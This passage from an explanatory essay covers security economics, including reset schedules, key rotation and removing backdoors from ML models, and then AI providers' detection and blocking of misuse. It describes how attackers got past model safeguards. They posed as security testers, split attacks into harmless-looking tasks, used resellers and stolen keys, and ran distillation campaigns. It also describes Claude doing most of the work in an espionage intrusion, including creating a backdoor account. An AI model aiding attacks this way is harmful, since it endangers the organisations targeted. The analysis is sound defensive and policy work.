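With daily resets and weekly attacks, the attacker has control 1/14 of the time, or about 7%. If the defender resets less often than the attacker attacks, the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the attacker a share of 1 − *a*/(2*d*).

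An attacker who knows the schedule keeps control for much longer by breaking in just after a reset. The table shows the share of time an attacker has control if they break in once a week.

| Time between resets | Attacker doesn't know the schedule | Attacker strikes just after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 14% |
| 3.5 days | 25% | 50% |
| 7 days | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 28 days | 88% | nearly 100% |

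Frequent resets can also make attacks unprofitable, which is deterrence by denial. If control of the server is worth $100 a day to an attacker and a break-in costs $300, the attacker has to keep control for more than three days to profit. Resetting the server slightly more often than every three days therefore deters even an attacker who knows the schedule. An attacker who doesn't know it keeps control for only half an interval on average, so resetting slightly more often than every six days is enough.

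The defender can reset often only if each reset costs little. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can restore from a clean copy within minutes. They also calculate the equilibrium when the attacker and defender each move at regular intervals without knowing the other's timing. If a break-in costs four times as much as a reset, the attacker has control 12.5% of the time and makes no profit. If both cost the same, each side has control half the time and neither profits.

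### Changing passwords and keys

Many companies make employees change their passwords every 90 days. A thief can learn this schedule and steal each new password soon after the change. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) therefore recommends changing passwords at random times.

In their example, control of an email account is worth $2 a day and a password change costs $17, mostly in employees' time. Suppose stealing a password costs $20. If the company changes passwords at unpredictable times, every ten days on average, a stolen password works for an average of ten days and earns the thief only the $20 it cost. But the changes cost the company $1.70 a day, or 85% of the account's daily value.

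If stealing a password costs only $4, the company's best strategy is to change it about every 289 days, which leaves the thief in control of the account about 94% of the time. Making passwords harder to steal would help much more than changing them on a better schedule.

A defender doesn't always need to reset at unpredictable times. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a game in which the attacker can see every reset and both sides have limited resources, and shows that regular resets can be a best response.

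Companies also replace cryptographic keys on a schedule, a practice called key rotation. Rotation is especially useful for decryption keys, because the owner is less likely to notice a thief reading messages than one forging signatures.

Replacing a key doesn't necessarily protect older messages. In a forward-secure system, the owner derives each new key from the previous one by a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, then deletes the old key. Someone who steals the current key can't decrypt messages encrypted with earlier keys, but can calculate the later ones. Other systems protect both past and future messages, but need a second party to help each time the key changes.

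### Renewing the shares of a secret

A company can also split a key between servers so that a thief has to break into all of them. Suppose the key is 742. One server stores a random number, 318, and the other stores 424, which add up to the key. If addition wraps around to 000 after 999, neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

A thief could still steal one share this month and the other next month. To prevent this, the servers regularly choose a new random number, add it to one share and subtract it from the other. If the number is 500, the shares become 818 and 924. They still add up to 742 on the odometer, but an old share and a new one don't. The servers also have to delete their old shares. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing.

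The thief now has to steal every share between two renewals. If the thief breaks into each server on one day in seven, independently of the others, and the servers reset and renew their shares every night, the thief gets both shares on one day in 49. With five servers, the thief would wait about 46 years on average (7^5 days). But if all five run the same faulty software, the thief can break into them all in one afternoon. The servers should therefore have different software and different administrators.

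If the key requires every share, losing one server also makes the key unusable. The company can instead split the key so that, for example, any three of five shares are enough. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes versions of FlipIt in which the attacker has to capture all the machines, just one, or some number in between.

### When resetting doesn't help

A reset removes the intruder but may leave open the way they got in. If the company reinstalls the same faulty program every night, an automated attack may take only an hour to get back in. The attacker then has control for 23 hours a day, or 96% of the time. The 7% in the earlier example holds only if each new break-in takes a week.

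Closing the route without a reset isn't enough either. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that installing a security update doesn't remove an intruder who got in through a flaw the defender didn't know about. The company may need to reinstall the machine's software as well as fix the flaw. It also has to protect the clean copy it reinstalls from, because an intruder who alters that copy will regain access with every reset. A new password is also useless if a hidden program on the employee's laptop records it.

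Resets also do little against a quick theft, since half a day is enough time to copy the customer file. They help more against intruders who stay. The breaches that Farhang and Grossklags examined took an average of 198 days to discover. A company that reinstalls its machines every 30 days will remove an intruder after 15 days on average, provided that the intruder can't get back in.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

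Scheduled resets don't help a bank whose loan classifier contained a backdoor from the start, because the supposedly clean copy contains it too. The bank may also be unable to detect the backdoor, since finding it could be as hard as forging a digital signature. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

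Alam and Saalmann explain the idea with a calculator that gives wrong answers for some unknown pairs of numbers. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *r* and has the calculator compute

(x + r) + (y − r)

The random number cancels out, so the correct answer is still x + y. Suppose the calculator works like the three-digit odometer and the user wants 38 + 57. If *r* is 412, the user works out the two new numbers separately and enters 450 + 645, which gives 95. Even if the calculator always gives the wrong answer for 38 + 57, it probably gives the right one for 450 + 645.

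The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. If the calculator is wrong for 15% of pairs, scattered at random, the majority of 11 answers is correct about 99.7% of the time.

Some attackers could defeat this simple version. All the pairs the user enters add up to 95, so an attacker could make the calculator wrong for exactly those pairs, which are only one in a thousand of all pairs. To prevent this, the user can pick two independent random numbers, *r* and *s*, have the calculator work out (x + r) + (y + s) and r + s, and subtract the second result from the first. Each pair entered is then completely random, so an attacker can make the method fail often only by corrupting the answers to a large share of all pairs. The user would notice that by testing the calculator on a few random sums.

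The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and the true price rises in a straight line with floor area. If the model gives $200,000 for 50 square metres and $400,000 for 100, the price for 75 should be $300,000, whatever the model itself gives for 75. With many features instead of one, the defender draws a random line through the input, gets the model's answers at two other points on that line and uses them to calculate a value for the input. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the calculated values.

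Goldwasser and colleagues choose these points so that each one, on its own, looks like a random ordinary input. The dishonest supplier therefore can't corrupt the model's answers at most of them without making the model inaccurate overall, which the defender can easily test. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas training a new model takes more examples as features are added.

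However, extending the line magnifies small errors. The basic method can guarantee an answer within $1,000 for a model with 100 features only if the original model is accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs. The requirement is less strict if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious.

The method also needs a lot of structure in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers close to a straight-line relationship or a polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. They assume inputs are spread evenly over the possible values, which real loan applications are not.

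Some structure of this kind is necessary. If the correct answer for each input were an independent coin toss, the answers to other inputs would give no information about it, and the defender would do no better than by collecting correct examples from scratch. Whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind is an open question, according to Alam and Saalmann. For now, the method proves that removal without detection is possible, but it is not a tool for cleaning large language models.

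### Adding noise to every input

Randomised smoothing needs less structure. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer the model gives most often. If a backdoor depends on the exact last digits of a loan amount, the noise will usually change those digits and remove the signal.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. That answer stays the same for every input within a distance

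R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random variable stays below with probability *p*. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so *R* is 0.64. In a picture of 1,000 pixels, this covers a change of up to 0.64 in one pixel or about 0.02 in every pixel. If only 60% of the copies agree, *R* falls to 0.13.

More noise increases *R* if agreement stays the same, but it makes inputs harder to recognise, so agreement and accuracy fall. An attacker can also make a change larger than *R*.

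Smoothing guarantees a stable answer, but that answer can still be wrong. A dishonest supplier can train the model to give the wrong answer for a chosen input and everything near it. The noisy copies will then agree on the wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy will hardly change. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying the model on inputs from the whole range instead of only those nearby. Smoothing therefore defends better against small changes to an honestly trained model's inputs than against a malicious supplier.

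### Proofs of honest training

The bank could instead require the supplier to provide a short cryptographic proof that the classifier came from running an agreed training program, much as some rollups prove that their account balances are correct. Alam and Saalmann explain that an honest party has to supply the random numbers for the training. Otherwise the supplier could follow the program exactly and still hide a backdoor in the random numbers.

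If the bank wants to use its own confidential loan records, it can train the classifier with the supplier through secure computation, so that neither sees the other's data. A version that withstands cheating also forces the supplier to follow the program.

Neither method excludes poisoned data. The supplier can run the agreed program correctly on loan records it has falsified, and the proof will still be valid. The bank would have to supply the data itself or check where it came from. These proofs also still need far too much computation to be practical for large models. A bank with good data and a small classifier might find it cheaper to train the classifier itself.

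### Costs compared with monitoring

The staff time that monitoring takes depends largely on how many alarms people have to check. Axelsson's imaginary site groups its log records into 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 117 hours a week. Preventive measures raise no alarms, but they can take up everyone's time. If stricter access rules make each of 500 employees wait five minutes a week for permission, the company loses about 42 hours a week, and if each waits 14 minutes, it loses as much time as it would checking the false alarms.

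For machine-learning models, the cost of extra computation depends mainly on the model's size. Suppose a bank smooths 1,000 loan decisions a day by running its classifier on 1,000 noisy copies of each application. If the classifier takes a millisecond per copy, this takes about 17 minutes a day. With a large model that costs one cent per answer, smoothing would raise the daily bill from $10 to $10,000. A monitor that checks each input once would then probably be much cheaper.

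A company can make an attack unprofitable without detecting it. Bowers and colleagues consider a company with 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. Breaking in costs an attacker $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, so an attacker who steals all the keys needs three months to recover the cost. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, at $1 per key, the attack loses money. The replacements cost the company about $40,000 a year.

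Now suppose that each stolen key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the theft, and that the attacker earns nothing if the theft is discovered. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then has a 37% chance of escaping notice, and needs about 248 days on average to recover the cost of the attack. The company can therefore replace its keys less often, which reduces its replacement cost to about $14,700 a year. On these assumed figures, monitoring of this quality is worth buying if it costs less than about $25,300 a year.

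## When AI companies monitor misuse and when they block it

A company that sells access to a large language model has customers it has never met, and a few of them will use the model to break into computers, run scams or develop weapons. The company can block such requests, or answer them and monitor for misuse afterwards. The large providers do both, and several publish reports on the misuse they find.

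### What a provider can do

When a provider runs a model on its own machines, it receives every request. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and a classifier can block harmful requests and answers. Investigators can later review an account's history, and the provider can then ban the account, ask the customer for proof of identity, or warn the victims and the police.

Some of these measures need a record of what the customer did. But some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests, often because the requests contain confidential information. Other developers publish their model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately.

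| Measure | Hosted model, logs kept | Hosted model, no logs | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, but users can undo it |
| Blocking with a classifier | Yes | Yes | Only if the user runs one |
| Reviewing past requests | Yes | No | No |
| Banning an account | Yes | Yes, on less evidence | No |
| Verifying customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warning victims or police | Yes | Rarely | No |

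Users can undo a public model's refusals by training it further, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese defence researcher who used its model Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets. The researcher had also connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude account but had no control over the other model.

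### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. The attackers' software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

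The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign, but by then a handful of intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

This was much too slow to stop a theft in progress. In one example, Claude needed two to six hours to log in to a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Detection may still have protected organisations that the group hadn't yet broken into.

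Banning the accounts also didn't remove the intruders from their victims' networks. In the database example, Claude created an extra user account that the attackers could use to get back in, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed their access on to other teams. Only the victims could cut off this access, so the warnings probably helped them more than the bans did.

The 2025 report gave no network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders, and some security researchers criticised it for this. The 2026 report gives such details for several of its cases.

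### How companies noticed other misuse

The 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for it, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is or how quickly the company usually notices it. The table compares three of these cases with the espionage campaign.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | What had already happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
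| Chinese espionage | Sustained activity | A handful of successful intrusions | Bans and warnings over ten days |
| Missile engineers in Yemen | Internal investigation | Test of a guided rocket, which apparently failed | Bans, but the engineers kept a simulation program that works without Claude |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Daily radio broadcasts | Ban and new automated detection |
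| Virus research planned at a military institute | A classifier blocked a request | The classifier had blocked the related requests too | Bans, but the operator of the service involved returned within days |

In the Yemeni case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The engineers concealed what their software was for and divided the work between sessions. Within hours of the failed test, they returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. A ban could deny them further help, but they would still have the guidance software that Claude had already helped them write.

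Late detection does less harm when an attack needs time to take effect. A propagandist, for example, has to win readers after writing the articles, which gives the provider extra time to detect the campaign. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little response, and the company banned the account before the network had built a real audience.

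Data thieves leave much less time to respond. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen access code to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic banned their accounts and worked with victims and the authorities, but only after the criminals had taken the data.

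Some attackers also use other people's accounts by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a model at the customer's expense. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners. Cancelling a stolen key stops its legitimate use too, and a thief with more keys can switch to another.

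Google found one planned attack without catching anyone misusing its model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a program for bypassing the second login step on a popular server-administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan, possibly before anyone had used the program. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google concluded that an AI model had helped write it, though probably not Gemini. Finding attacks this way doesn't require monitoring the model, so investigators can do it even if the attacker uses a model with public weights.

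Attackers' speed is also a problem for Google's investigators. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in one case attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers romance scams, other fraud and covert influence campaigns. One example shows posts by six X accounts that match comments generated by a single ChatGPT account (reproduced in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, 2026). Investigators can make such a match only if the provider has kept a record of what its model wrote.

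### Harmless-looking parts of a harmful task

A single request may reveal little about the project it belongs to. Suppose a harmful project needs four kinds of help, and one ordinary customer in ten asks for each kind in a given month. If these requests are independent, one customer in 10,000 asks for all four. A provider with a million customers then has about 100 such accounts to investigate. But if the attacker uses a separate account for each kind of help, each account looks like the roughly 290,000 ordinary accounts that ask for exactly one kind.

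Procurement for weapons programmes is hard to spot from individual requests. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents, and each request looked mundane. The purpose became clear only from all the requests together, including those for briefings on how to get round European trade controls.

Sometimes even a complete conversation doesn't reveal the harm. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in the conversations showed that the customers were being deceived or how the studio charged them.

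A provider can look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or network addresses. Attackers make this harder by buying access from resellers. In one case, more than a dozen unrelated customers used a single account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account's history therefore combined many people's activity, and one customer's grant application for research on poxviruses was a tiny part of it.

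Attackers can hide even more by using several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and for suggesting replies to its human workers. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, but companies can start sharing only after one of them notices something suspicious.

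### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also do it without permission by sending a model millions of questions and recording the answers.

Anthropic says it has detected such campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. These are its figures for five of them:

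| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic competes with all five companies, and both the counts and the attributions are its own.

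The campaigns were large, but individual accounts could look ordinary. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace the network to an organisation, so it can act against all the accounts together. It also uses classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

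Bans did not stop the largest campaign. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts in one pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. By the time a provider notices a campaign, the copying company may also have enough answers to improve its own model, and the provider can't take them back. Anthropic's own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

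Blocking requests immediately also has a disadvantage, because an adaptive attacker learns which methods fail. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. If the provider instead waits before banning accounts, the attacker learns less about how they were detected but gets more answers in the meantime.

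Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full. This change works even against fraudulent accounts that nobody has identified, but honest customers also lose access to the full reasoning.

Google (2026) also describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that Google blocked more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning.

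Copying can also weaken the provider's other defences. Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and its research suggests a copied model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the recorded exchanges contained little about them. If the copying company then publishes the weights, nobody can monitor how people use them.

### Biological research and hacking

Providers have a strong reason to block help with biological weapons before it reaches the user. If someone releases a virus that spreads between people, an investigator who reads the conversation the next day can't undo the release. Anthropic says it could once show that its models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but can no longer be sure. It therefore released recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that restrict a wide range of biological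 questions.

A block can limit the harm before anyone notices a suspicious user. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with older or smaller models because classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic, which was judging its own safeguards, estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. With detection alone, the researcher would have had weeks of help from the company's best models.

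In computer security, most requests that could help an attacker come from people doing legitimate work. A company checking its own server for weaknesses may ask the same questions as an intruder. Blocking all such requests would deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it can make sense for a provider to answer many of them and watch for signs of an attack. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse.

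Some cyberattacks also do permanent damage, however, and providers block more as their models improve. Anthropic gave its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. It found no malicious cyber operations on either model in the period covered by its 2026 report. Attackers may have avoided these models because of the safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

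Providers also allow some risky biology. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which can serve as medicines or as weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people developing painkillers, because providers often can't tell from the request alone whether a project is for a medicine or a weapon.

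Anthropic concludes that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users, while classifiers block the most dangerous requests. Providers would check who these users are and where they work, and keep enough data to notice misuse later. Anthropic says other AI companies have taken similar steps. Anthropic already requires some customers to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't.

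Verified access makes attribution much easier, but it doesn't show what a customer intends. The researchers in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, some at state institutions, so many could presumably have proved their qualifications. Criminals can also get around identity checks. One group sent people to fake verification pages for other online services, let them complete the real check, and then took over the verified session.

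### Wrong refusals and missed requests

Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested a version of Claude on 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get round its safeguards. Adding classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. The test used an older model and no human attackers, so it doesn't show how well current classifiers stop determined people.

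They do help explain why providers treat different harms differently. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, one of which is a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. An extra refusal rate of 0.38% means about 38,000 wrong refusals a day. If each wastes a dollar's worth of a customer's time, customers lose $38,000 worth of time for a 95% chance of stopping the attempt. That is a very small price if the attempt could start a pandemic, but far too high if it would only produce another fraudulent email.

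The average also doesn't show that wrong refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles the prohibited kind, such as virologists. Some of them look for answers elsewhere. A platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Its developers described this to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals. That may be a fair description for a scientist developing a vaccine, but the platform also served virus research planned at a military institute.

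People who want stricter blocking can point to the Yemeni engineers, who got help after many refusals. With a 4.4% success rate, an attacker who made 16 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers learn from failures, so real attempts aren't independent, but repeated failures also give the provider a reason to investigate. Even a single block can alert the provider, as when Anthropic began investigating the virologists' platform after one blocked request.

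A classifier can also stop working properly without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk, though not above "low". Providers therefore need to check regularly that their classifiers still block prohibited requests, as DigiNotar should have checked that its daily comparison of certificates was still running.

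### Whether bans deter anyone

None of these company reports contains evidence that bans deter people from misusing AI models, and several describe people who came back. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was developing the platform under new identities within weeks. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

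A ban costs an attacker little if a new account is cheap. Suppose an account earns a fraudster $500 before the provider bans it, and a replacement costs $20. The fraudster makes $480 per account even if the provider bans every one. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers trying out software that registers accounts automatically and gets past the checks meant to stop it. Identity checks and bans on whole networks could raise the price of a replacement, but it would have to reach at least $500 to remove the profit in this example.

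Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is deterrence by denial, but it moved the copying to other models instead of ending it.

The published cases probably make bans look less effective than they are, because someone who gives up after a ban doesn't appear in a later report. People without access to resellers or stolen keys may well stop. To find out whether they do, companies would have to track what banned users do next, including on competitors' services. Vu and colleagues could judge the effect of police seizures on denial-of-service attacks because they had data on the total number of attacks. There is no comparable public count for the misuse of AI models.
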